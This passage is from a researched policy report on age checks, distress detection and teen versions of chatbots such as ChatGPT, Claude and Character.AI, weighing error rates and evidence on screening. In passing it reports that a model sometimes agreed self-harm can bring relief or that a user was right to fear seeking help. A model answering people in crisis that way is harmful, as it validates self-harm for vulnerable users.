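A well-designed credential also prevents the bank from finding out where she uses it, and the company from telling that two proofs came from the same person. Some simpler designs don't prevent the bank from finding out. A bank could, for example, issue a batch of single-use vouchers, each with a serial number and the words "over 18". A company that saw one voucher would learn only that she is over 18, but the bank would recognise the serial number if the company ever showed it the voucher. In 2025 Google proposed a design that needs no issuer, because the phone builds the proof directly from the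 data in a passport. Lueks and colleagues caution that this design depends on very recent cryptography that other experts have yet to check.

A credential cannot show who is holding the phone. If an older cousin completes the check on a 14-year-old's device, the 14-year-old can pass as an adult for as long as the credential lasts, and better cryptography would not prevent this. Repeating the check at every visit would make it harder to get round, but would also reveal every visit to the third party. Privacy and reliability therefore conflict, though much less than when every website keeps copies of passports. Lueks and colleagues favour credentials and device-based checks.

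### How accurately software can judge a face

The best public tests of face estimation come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory. It runs companies' software on large sets of official photographs and reports the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and real age. According to NIST, the best algorithm in 2014 had an error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the real age for 67% of people. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that by October 2024 the best average error across both sexes and 13 ages was a little under 2.8 years.

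Results for teenagers matter more here. An algorithm from the British company Yoti had the lowest error for ages 13 to 16, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. But it placed only 57% of these teenagers in the right age band. Yoti still led this category when NIST updated its results in mid-2025, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*.

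An error of two or three years is a serious problem near a legal threshold, even though most people would do no better at judging age from a photograph. Suppose an algorithm's errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 2.75 years and no tendency to guess too high or too low. A boy of seventeen and a half would then pass as 18 or over about 44% of the time.

The usual remedy is a buffer age set above the legal one. Shops in Britain, for example, ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25, although the legal drinking age is 18. With the same imaginary algorithm and a buffer at 25, the boy would pass only about 1.5% of the time. But about nine in ten people aged twenty and a half would also fail and have to prove their age some other way, as would one in 18 of those aged thirty and a half. Face estimation with a buffer therefore excuses most older adults from showing a document,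 but most younger adults still have to show one.

Real errors don't follow a neat bell curve. NIST tests age thresholds of 25, 28 and 31, which leave a buffer above 18 (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*). In the first round of tests, in May 2024, the share of minors whom the software judged to be over 25 ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% in one set of photographs, depending on the algorithm, according to Biometric Update. The lowest rate is respectable, but a company using the worst algorithm with a seven-year buffer could still let in about a third of the minors who tried. Algorithms have improved since then, but a law that requires only "age estimation" would allow companies to use the worst algorithm as well as the best. Accuracy also varies with sex and skin tone.

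Australia's government funded the Age Assurance Technology Trial before the country's minimum age for social media took effect. The trial's organisers concluded in 2025 that age checks could work in Australia, though no single method suited every service. Australia's ABC reported that in early results from schools, face scans guessed pupils' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases. That may be accurate enough to tell a 12-year-old from an adult, but not to enforce a minimum age of 16 among pupils in the same class.

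Buffers are also harder to use with age limits of 13 and 16. A buffer works at 18 because most adults can prove their age with a document. If a company set a buffer of 20 for a rule that starts at 16, it would have to ask most 16-to-19-year-olds for documents, and some of them have none. This may be one reason why California, which distinguishes four age groups, asks parents to enter the age instead of having software estimate it. The developmental evidence supports several age limits rather than one, but the lower limits are the hardest to enforce with the technology.

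### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began using age prediction, its version of age inference, in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that a model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics that people talk about. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that since August the system has automatically moved anyone it classifies as a minor into the teenage version of ChatGPT.

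Such a system can mistake adults for teenagers. A mother who uses her own account to help her son with algebra every afternoon produces much the same record as a pupil, and a teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT might too. OpenAI doesn't publish the weight it gives to each signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how often this happens. Soon after the launch, adults complained that they had been put in the teenage version and that getting out of it would invade their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

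An adult can appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona sends it a date of birth or an estimated age and deletes the images within seven days. Adults who verify their age are exempt from further age prediction. ChatGPT therefore combines all the main methods. It first relies on the age the user gives, then checks whether the user's behaviour contradicts it, and uses a face or document check if the user objects.

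This order is sensible because most adults never have to prove their age. OpenAI also emails people when a new prediction moves them out of the adult version, so they know they can contest it. But an appeal only helps adults who were wrongly restricted. A 14-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to complain, and nobody else is likely to notice the error.

Common Sense Media tested for misses of this kind in September 2026. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. Some told ChatGPT that they were 13, and its replies acknowledged their age. OpenAI moved none of the accounts to the teenage version and never asked the testers to prove their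 age.

If the system missed each underage account independently 12% of the time, even three accounts would all escape detection only about once in 600 tests. So either the system performs far worse than that or the test accounts were unusually hard cases. The second explanation is plausible, at least in part, because the accounts had little history and a stated age of 19, and a week may be too short. But a real 13-year-old who lies about her age when she signs up is in the same position for her first week, when some of the worst conversations could take place.

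More troubling, ChatGPT used the user's stated age of 13 when it wrote its answers, while OpenAI's system continued to treat the account as an adult's. OpenAI accepts a user's word that she is 13 when she creates an account, and it could accept the same statement in a conversation. This would sometimes misclassify an adult, such as a novelist writing in a child's voice, but the novelist could appeal.

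### Why the errors mattered for adult mode

The accuracy of age prediction became a business problem for OpenAI when it planned to allow erotic conversations. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced this "adult mode" in October 2025 and said the company was ready to keep minors out. OpenAI scheduled it for December, then postponed it to early 2026. In January its advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get access.

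The Wall Street Journal then reported that, at one stage of testing, the age-prediction system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. It also reported an internal estimate that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, according to NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. In late March OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, gives an error rate of about 10% for users in general, so the 12% and 10% figures may measure different things.

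Age errors were only one reason for the decision. Engineers had trouble training a model to write erotica without also producing illegal scenarios, some employees thought the project did not fit the company's mission, and investors saw too little profit in it for the risk. In September OpenAI still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The episode shows that a miss rate can be tolerable for one purpose and not for another. When OpenAI began using age prediction, a missed teenager got the ordinary adult chatbot, which already refused to write erotica. With adult mode, the same error would have given the teenager a chatbot that would continue a sexual conversation for as long as the teenager wanted.

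### What a 12% miss rate would mean

With 100 million users under 18, an age check that misclassifies 12% of them as adults gives 12 million the adult version instead of the teenage one.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many adults the system restricts by mistake, so the rest of the calculation needs assumptions. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million adult users and the system wrongly restricts 2% of them, or 16 million. The teenage version would then have 104 million users, about 15% of them adults.

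The estimate of 12 million missed teenagers may be too high. Teenagers who give their real age go straight into the teenage version, so the system only has to detect those who don't. If half of the 100 million teenagers give their real age and the system misses 12% of the rest, it misses 6 million. But teenagers who lie about their age may be better than average at passing for adults, in which case the system would miss more than 12% of them. They may also be the ones who most want what the teenage version leaves out.

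OpenAI could miss fewer minors by moving people to the teenage version on weaker evidence, but it would also move more adults by mistake. The table gives rough estimates of this trade-off. It assumes that the system gives every user a score, that scores for minors and for adults follow bell curves of the same width, and that the current threshold produces the 12% and 2% above. The real curves surely differ, but any threshold involves a similar trade-off.

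| Minors missed | Minors with the adult version | Adults wrongly restricted | Number of such adults | Adults as a share of the teenage version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 million | 0.8% | 7 million | 8% |
| 12% | 12 million | 2% | 16 million | 15% |
| 5% | 5 million | 5.7% | 45 million | 32% |
| 2% | 2 million | 12% | 96 million | 49% |

Each further reduction in the miss rate restricts more adults for each additional minor it protects. Going from a 12% miss rate to 5% would protect 7 million more minors and restrict 29 million more adults, or about four adults for each minor. Going from 5% to 2% would restrict about 17 adults for each additional minor. At a 2% miss rate, half of the people in the teenage version would be adults.

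Whether a ratio of four to one is acceptable depends on how much each kind of error harms the person affected. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version can still ask about tax, and can leave it by submitting a selfie to Persona. If the minors the check misses are likely to come to serious harm, the adult's inconvenience is small by comparison. If those minors would use the adult version only for chemistry homework, millions of people would be submitting selfies for almost no benefit.

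A document check is the obvious way to reduce both errors at once. If OpenAI required one from everybody, it would miss few minors except those with an adult's help. But it would have to check 800 million adults to find the 12 million minors it now misses, or about 67 adults for each minor. OpenAI can avoid most of those checks by inferring age first and asking for documents only in doubtful cases, so the accuracy of the inference matters a great deal.

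### What happened where checks became law

Pornography sites provide the longest record of how people respond to age checks, which laboratory tests can't show. Many American states and Britain now require these sites to verify ages.

David Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in states that had passed age-verification laws with searches in similar states that had not. Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be somewhere else, rose by 24%. Pornhub often complied by blocking the whole state, so part of the fall reflects its withdrawal rather than the checks.

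The law thus changed which site people searched for, but probably had less effect on how much pornography they watched. These percentages can't be added up, though, because the two sites started from different levels and searches don't measure visits. Most of the people searching were presumably adults, so the figures would look much the same if 15-year-olds gave up at the first obstacle while adults went elsewhere. In that case, the law would have done what its supporters wanted.

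Britain's age checks began on July 25, 2025. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that visits to Pornhub from Britain fell by 47% in about two weeks. This probably overstates the fall, because someone using a VPN may look like a visitor from another country. Ofcom, the regulator, reported that daily users of VPN apps, which can hide a user's location and so get around the checks, rose from about 650,000 to a peak of more than 1.4 million in August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. The data don't separate children from adults who would rather not show identification.

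Australia's rule is closer to a chatbot rule because it applies to accounts. Since December 10, 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. By mid-January, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the eSafety Commissioner. Platforms evidently can find many underage users when the law requires it. But many children had several accounts, and the total doesn't measure how many children kept one, opened a new one or moved to a service the rule doesn't cover. Judging the rule would require knowing how many under-16s still use social media and whether those who stopped are better off.

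Lueks and colleagues conclude that any age check can make access harder but far from impossible, because users can avoid it. But age limits on tobacco seem to reduce smoking even though shops sometimes break them, and an age check might likewise put off a 13-year-old who is idly curious about romantic roleplay.

The check is less likely to stop a lonely 15-year-old who already talks to a companion every night. He has a strong reason to get round it, and the American search data suggest that he might look for a chatbot whose maker ignores the law. That chatbot would have no crisis line, no parental alerts and nobody checking how it answers.

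## Screening users for mental-health risk and other vulnerability

Age checks don't identify vulnerable adults. To find them, a company could screen people before they start using the chatbot, or look for signs of trouble in what they write.

### Screening people before they start

Entry screening could mean a questionnaire, a declaration such as "I have never had a psychotic illness", or a check of the user's medical records. Few people defend any of these for general-purpose chatbots, and none of the American laws described earlier requires them. The clearest example is the Therabot trial, which screened out the people at greatest risk. Screening was easier there because trial volunteers expect personal questions.

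A questionnaire would miss many of the people it was meant to find. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, asks how often in the past two weeks someone has thought of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Louzon and colleagues (2016) found that American veterans who reported such thoughts were more likely to die by suicide, but about 72% of those who died by suicide had answered "not at all". Some may have hidden their thoughts or developed them later.

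Medical records would reveal some things that people hide, but a diagnosis can remain on file long after the danger has passed. The man with schizophrenia who has been well for ten years would fail a records check. Such a check might also have missed Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. Her therapist, parents and best friend did not know she was suicidal, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She had confided for months in a ChatGPT therapist she called Harry, and those conversations contained the signs that would have identified her.

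Another advantage of detecting risk during a conversation is that the response can be temporary, whereas a failed questionnaire labels the account until somebody removes the label. When some users complained in September 2025 that ChatGPT was switching to another model during emotional conversations, OpenAI explained that it made the switch message by message. A user who was distressed one night could therefore have the ordinary model back by morning.

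### How companies detect distress

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to notice distress, reply with care and suggest sources of help. On Claude.ai, its public service, Anthropic also uses a classifier, a small separate AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. If it finds any, a banner appears with a helpline for the user's country. Under Anthropic's published protocol, the banner is also meant for people who are worried about someone else and for people reading or writing fiction about suicide. It doesn't prevent a novelist from continuing to work on a suicide scene.

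OpenAI may also change which model answers. In September 2025 it said that it was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to "reasoning" models, which it said apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). This probably made users in distress safer at first, but by October they would apparently have been safer with the default model. In the system card for GPT-5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI scored its models from 0 to 1 on mental-health conversations. The reasoning model scored 0.47, compared with 0.25 for August's default model and 0.94 for October's.

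Warning signs can be spread over several conversations. A request that looks ordinary on Wednesday means something different if the user talked about suicide on Monday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs in rare, high-risk cases. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's tests, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes about the user.

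OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose a friend or relative to be alerted if they may be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact has to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the chat.

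OpenAI is stricter with users who threaten other people than with users at risk of self-harm. Its reviewers can ban those who threaten others and refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. None of its responses to self-harm described here cuts off access to the chatbot.

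Other kinds of vulnerability are harder to detect. The same post gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says he can drive around the clock because he is invincible. ChatGPT might respond as if this were a joke. The bereaved lawyer's dependence would be even harder to spot, and safety summaries would not help because they cover only self-harm and harm to others.

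### How often the safeguards fail

The two companies' published figures mostly measure how well the models reply. Good replies matter at least as much as a banner, but in the reports described here, neither company says how often its detector misses someone in danger or flags someone who is safe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports some of the most detailed results. On single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, the model on Claude.ai gave a harmless answer every time. It refused 0.45% of harmless questions on the same subjects. In 94% of longer conversations with a simulated user (±7 percentage points), it behaved appropriately throughout.

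Without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai, the last figure fell to 60%, give or take 14 points. Other companies build products on the same model and can omit those instructions, so a person in crisis may be much less safe with one of those products than on Claude.ai. Reviewers also faulted the model for sometimes agreeing that self-harm can bring relief, or that a user was right to fear seeking help, even while it discouraged self-harm and recommended talking to someone.

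Anthropic instructs Claude.ai to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of disordered eating. Without this instruction, the model tended to calculate calories for people who described restricting their food, most often to persuade them to eat more. The instruction can protect the girl recovering from anorexia only if something in the conversation indicates her illness.

OpenAI's latest figures are harder to interpret. The company reported in May 2026 that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In September, OpenAI said that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was also safer when the danger emerged from context, and refused fewer harmless requests. The standard for a good answer is itself somewhat uncertain, because clinicians who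 judged replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

Independent testers have also found progress. In August 2026, Transluce, a research nonprofit, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of leading models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with stories and roleplay about suicide. This weakness matters because anyone can hide a real plan by calling it a story. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

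One test did measure something close to detection. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, reports that a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. The sample is very small, and Moen writes for a company that has its own app.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a company runs a detector on 1,000,000 weekly users. If OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT applies, 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 1,350 and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, that adds 9,985 people, and only about 12% of all flags are correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of those users, there would be about 1,000 wrong flags, and about 57% of all flags would be correct.

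These error rates are invented, and a real detector may do better or worse. But OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.

A precision of 12% is tolerable if a flag only produces a helpline banner. For each person who may need the helpline, about seven others see a banner they can ignore. Some of those seven may be glad of it, because they are worried about a friend or are less well than they seem from their messages. However, people learn to ignore warnings that appear too often, and a grieving user may feel brushed off. These drawbacks are small compared with the chance of reaching someone who is planning suicide.

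If flagged users lost access, about seven people would lose the chatbot by mistake for each person correctly flagged. A more accurate detector would reduce that number but would not help the people it correctly flagged. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in a primer on suicide prevention for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describe chatbots as de facto mental health support for millions of people. Someone whose account is closed just after they reveal a suicide plan to a chatbot may have nobody else to tell. Even with a perfect detector, it is therefore doubtful that restricting people leaves them better off than the alternatives would, which is premise 4 of the argument for restriction.

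Errors also accumulate if their consequences are permanent. If the detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of users every week, about 41% of people who never showed any signs of risk would be flagged at least once within a year. The share would probably be lower, because the errors would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime writers and nurses. This hardly matters if a flag only brings up a temporary banner, but a company that permanently banned flagged users could end up excluding a substantial part of its users over messages the detector misread.

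Human review can remove many wrong flags before anyone acts on them, but only if there are few enough to read. Applied to 800 million weekly users, the hypothetical detector would produce about nine million flags a week. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact reviewers as a small team. They can probably keep up only because few users have named a contact, or because the system passes on just the most alarming cases and so misses more of the others.

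### What doctors have learned about predicting suicide

Psychiatrists have had little success predicting who will attempt suicide. Franklin and colleagues (2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research on risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. No kind of factor predicted them much better than chance, and predictions had not improved over that time.

Combining many factors in a statistical model works better, but suicide is so rare that most of the people a model flags will not die by it. Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 such models. Most were good at ranking people by risk, but when a model classed someone as likely to die by suicide, it was usually right in 1% of cases or fewer. Roughly 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, or 140 in a million. In a group of a million, a test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would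 flag 126 people who were going to die by suicide and about 10,000 who were not.

Machine-learning algorithms do not reliably identify people who will harm themselves or die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies of such algorithms, based on more than 35 million medical records. The algorithms classed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low-risk. About 6% of the people they classed as high-risk went on to die by suicide.

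Checking what a user has just written for signs of risk, as a chatbot company can, is easier than predicting what people will do months or years later, as researchers tried to do in these studies. The studies are therefore strongest as evidence against screening users at entry. They are also evidence against treating a flagged message as a prediction of suicide, because most people who express suicidal thoughts do not go on to kill themselves.

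In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, tells staff not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who should be offered treatment or sent home. It tells them to ask what each patient needs instead. A hospital that ignored this advice would at least give more care to patients with high scores, whereas a chatbot company that excluded high scorers would give them less.

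### Whether people would stop talking

People may hide their distress once they know a company is looking for it. There is good evidence from medicine that people do this when disclosure could harm them. Warner and colleagues (2011) studied American soldiers from one brigade who had returned from Iraq. The soldiers completed the army's routine health screening, which went on their records, and many also answered an anonymous survey. They reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on the anonymous survey.

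Pilots face something closer to an access condition, because they can lose their medical certificate, and therefore their job, if they admit to certain illnesses. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 American pilots. About 56% said they had avoided health care for fear of losing the certificate, and about 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. The pilots volunteered for the survey, so those with a grievance may be overrepresented. But even half these rates would mean that many pilots were avoiding treatment because of the rule, and that some were flying with untreated illnesses.

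Therapy patients hide things for similar reasons. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 people why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all being hospitalized against their will, while fewer cited shame. Almost half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were smaller or they had more control over it.

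If chatbot users behave in the same way, a company that removed access from people in distress would soon detect fewer of them, because they would leave out whatever triggered the rule. Those who kept using the chatbot while in distress would then get worse answers, since Kempermann and colleagues found that advice to highly vulnerable people became safer when the question included more about them.

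The usual reply is that companies can respond helpfully, so that people have no reason to hide their vulnerability. The therapy patients' answers support this, since most feared what would follow, not the conversation itself. Trusted Contact takes the same approach by letting users choose who hears about a crisis and keeping the chat private.

People may object to screening even when it is meant to help them. In October 2014 Samaritans, the British suicide-prevention charity, launched Samaritans Radar, which scanned people's tweets without their consent and, when it found worrying phrases, emailed any of their followers who had signed up for alerts. Many objected that it could alert a bully as easily as a friend, and some said they would stop tweeting about their mental health. Samaritans suspended the tool after nine days.

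The response to a user flagged as at risk also has to help them. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg, but it is not known whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to be connected to someone trained to assess them and get them to care. Miller and colleagues (2017) studied eight American emergency departments that began screening every patient for suicide risk. The share of at-risk patients who attempted suicide over the next year barely changed, from 22.9% before universal screening to 21.5% after. It fell to 18.5% when staff also gave these patients a safety plan and followed up by telephone.

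A safety plan is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. Anthropic now offers a free one alongside the helplines in Claude, but without the telephone calls, which may have produced much of the effect in the trial.

### Limits that users set for themselves

Someone who knows his own weak points could set limits in advance. While he is well, the man with bipolar disorder could tell ChatGPT to refuse for 48 hours any request to invest more than $1,000. The lawyer could limit herself to half an hour of use after ten at night. Someone recovering from anorexia could block calorie counts permanently. Others might exclude themselves from a chatbot altogether, as gamblers can with Gamstop.

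Letting users choose their own limits in advance avoids most of the objections to screening. No one has to detect vulnerability, so no one is wrongly flagged, and the lawyer can ask for a time limit without revealing a diagnosis. It is also hardly paternalistic, since the user has consented. A conflict can still arise if he becomes manic and demands that ChatGPT lift the limit immediately. Making him wait is reasonable if he chose that delay beforehand, when he was able to exercise his own judgment.

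Psychiatrists already use advance statements, in which a patient sets out while well how he wants to be treated in a crisis. De Jong and colleagues (2016) combined four randomised trials and found that advance statements reduced compulsory admissions to hospital by 23%. In a 2025 paper on chatbots and psychosis, Morrin and colleagues proposed a digital version, in which a patient and his care team would agree on instructions for the chatbot, including what it should do if warning signs of a relapse appear.

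Limits can work even when they are easy to ignore. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users a tool for limiting their time on social media and other tempting apps. Using it was optional, but it reduced their time on those apps by about 16% over three months. A similar tool might help the lawyer if she wants to cut down on her long evenings with ChatGPT, but it would not affect the widower, who doesn't want to cut down.

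Voluntary limits miss people who do not know about them or do not want them. In a test for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT did not mention its Trusted Contact feature when a new user signed up. When she asked about it in voice mode, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Some of the people most at risk do want such a feature. In focus groups held by Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that people who had never told anyone would respond to a chatbot's suggestion, because they often believe they are a burden. Offering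 every new user the choice at sign-up, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact, would reach more of these people before a crisis without asking anyone whether they were ill.

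## Excluding users, restricting them, or protecting everyone

A company that thinks a 15-year-old is using its chatbot can shut him out, move him to a restricted version, or make the ordinary version safe enough that his age matters less. Premise 4 of the argument for restricting people requires that a restriction leave them better off than the alternatives would. A ban that is better than doing nothing therefore doesn't satisfy the premise if a restricted version or a safer product would be better.

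### How Character.AI excluded teenagers

Character.AI is the clearest case of exclusion. In October 2025, facing several lawsuits, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It first limited their chats to two hours a day, then ended them on November 25. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the ban affected about 10% of the platform's 20 million users.

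The company said it had received questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concern is a stronger reason for exclusion than the usual worry that a chatbot will write something sexual or dangerous, because a better filter would not resolve it. If the harm comes from long hours of conversation, a restricted version would have to limit conversation time as well as content.

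Teenagers banned from Character.AI's chats could still use Stories, in which they make choices in a structured adventure instead of chatting freely, according to Roth (2025), in *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats*. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Stories still let them set up explicit and romantic scenarios. Some teenagers probably kept using the chats as well, since *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, notes that signing up with a false age was easy.

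### Where the excluded users went

Some teenagers presumably did not look for another chatbot. Others asked on Reddit for alternatives, and small developers recruited them there, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Dennis Colley, who launched a companion site called HereHaven in January 2026, said that he was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were aged roughly 16 to 25. Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed ask for no proof of age beyond a tick box. The developer of another site, Seewa AI, could read every conversation, although the site told users that their chats were encrypted. He had also built a system that emails messages such as "I miss you" to people who stop writing.

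Suppose a replacement like this is three times as likely to harm a teenager as the product that excluded him. If the teenagers who don't move to it use nothing, exclusion reduces the total harm only if fewer than a third move. Nobody knows the real figures. OpenCharacter, which found many of its early users in Character.AI communities, has about 100,000 users, according to the developer who sold it. That is far fewer than two million, but OpenCharacter is one of dozens of such sites. The calculation ignores any good the chatbot did, and it treats all teenagers alike, although the most attached are probably the most likely to look for a replacement.

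Teenagers might also move to something safer. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, cites a study that ran 75 simulated crisis conversations between adolescents and 25 chatbots. Companion chatbots responded less appropriately than general-purpose ones and were worse at referring users to help. A teenager who leaves Character.AI for ChatGPT may therefore be better off, but if ChatGPT excludes teenagers, they may turn to companion apps that handle crises worse. Character.AI's ban is therefore a poor model for general-purpose chatbots unless companion apps also exclude teenagers.

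### What teenagers lost

Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) quotes a teenager who "cried over it for days". In Child Mags' *How do teens really use AI companions?*, researchers regretted that the ban had also ended playful and creative uses. Some Reddit users studied by Namvarpour and colleagues wanted apps to keep sexual material from minors but objected to losing comfort and creative writing along with it. One said an app had helped with their mental health until an age rule shut them out. Users also wanted time to adjust and something to use instead.

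Teenagers' grief at losing a chatbot doesn't prove that it was good for them. People who give up cigarettes are often miserable, and severe distress may be a sign of dependence. Teenagers who felt relieved also had less reason to post about it. But the posts are useful evidence about how to withdraw access. Character.AI gave its under-18 users less than four weeks' notice. Namvarpour and colleagues cite recent work that recommends notice, help with the transition and a copy of the chat history, which would help teenagers whether or not the ban was wise.

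### Claude's minimum age

Anthropic excludes minors from Claude, its general-purpose chatbot. Its terms require users to be at least 18, and people confirm their age when they sign up. In December 2025 the company said that it uses a classifier to flag users who reveal in conversation that they are under 18, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

Anthropic's ban on minors does teenagers little harm while ChatGPT and Gemini admit them from the age of 13. It would do more harm if every careful company did the same. The ban also works badly for a 15-year-old whose father hits her. If she mentions her age while asking Claude for help, she may lose her account, even though Claude would need to consider her age to give a good answer.

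### What ChatGPT for Teens changes

OpenAI chose to restrict teenagers' use of ChatGPT rather than exclude them. ChatGPT for Teens, launched on August 18, 2026, uses the same app and model as the ordinary chatbot. Common Sense Media explains that OpenAI adds extra instructions, filters and settings for users it believes are 13 to 17. OpenAI says the chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. An OpenAI executive quoted by Constantin says it should not call itself a friend either. For schoolwork, Study Mode guides pupils through a problem with questions instead of giving the answer.

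Parents can add controls if they have their own account. Consumer Reports explains that either the parent or the teenager sends an email invitation to link the two accounts. The parent can then limit sensitive content and turn off image generation or the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Parents can also set Quiet Hours, when the app is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in Study Mode. OpenAI alerts the parent if it detects a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence, and since September it has also sent alerts about disordered eating. But a teenager can decline the link or end it at any time, and then nobody receives alerts.

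Teenagers can set the chatbot to be warmer and more enthusiastic, as Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out. These settings work against the aim of keeping it from seeming like a friend.

### How the teenage version performed

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts for weeks before the launch, so it could send the same prompts again afterwards. Fowler (2026) summarises the results in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

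| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Hotline referrals fell most for depression, from 63% to 3%, and fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. Nearly every ChatGPT reply to these prompts included a question before the launch, such as whether the user felt faint or had chest pain, compared with 13% of replies afterwards.

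Other results were better. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder asked how little she could eat, it declined to give a number. It urged her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician, which is the kind of answer the girl recovering from anorexia would need.

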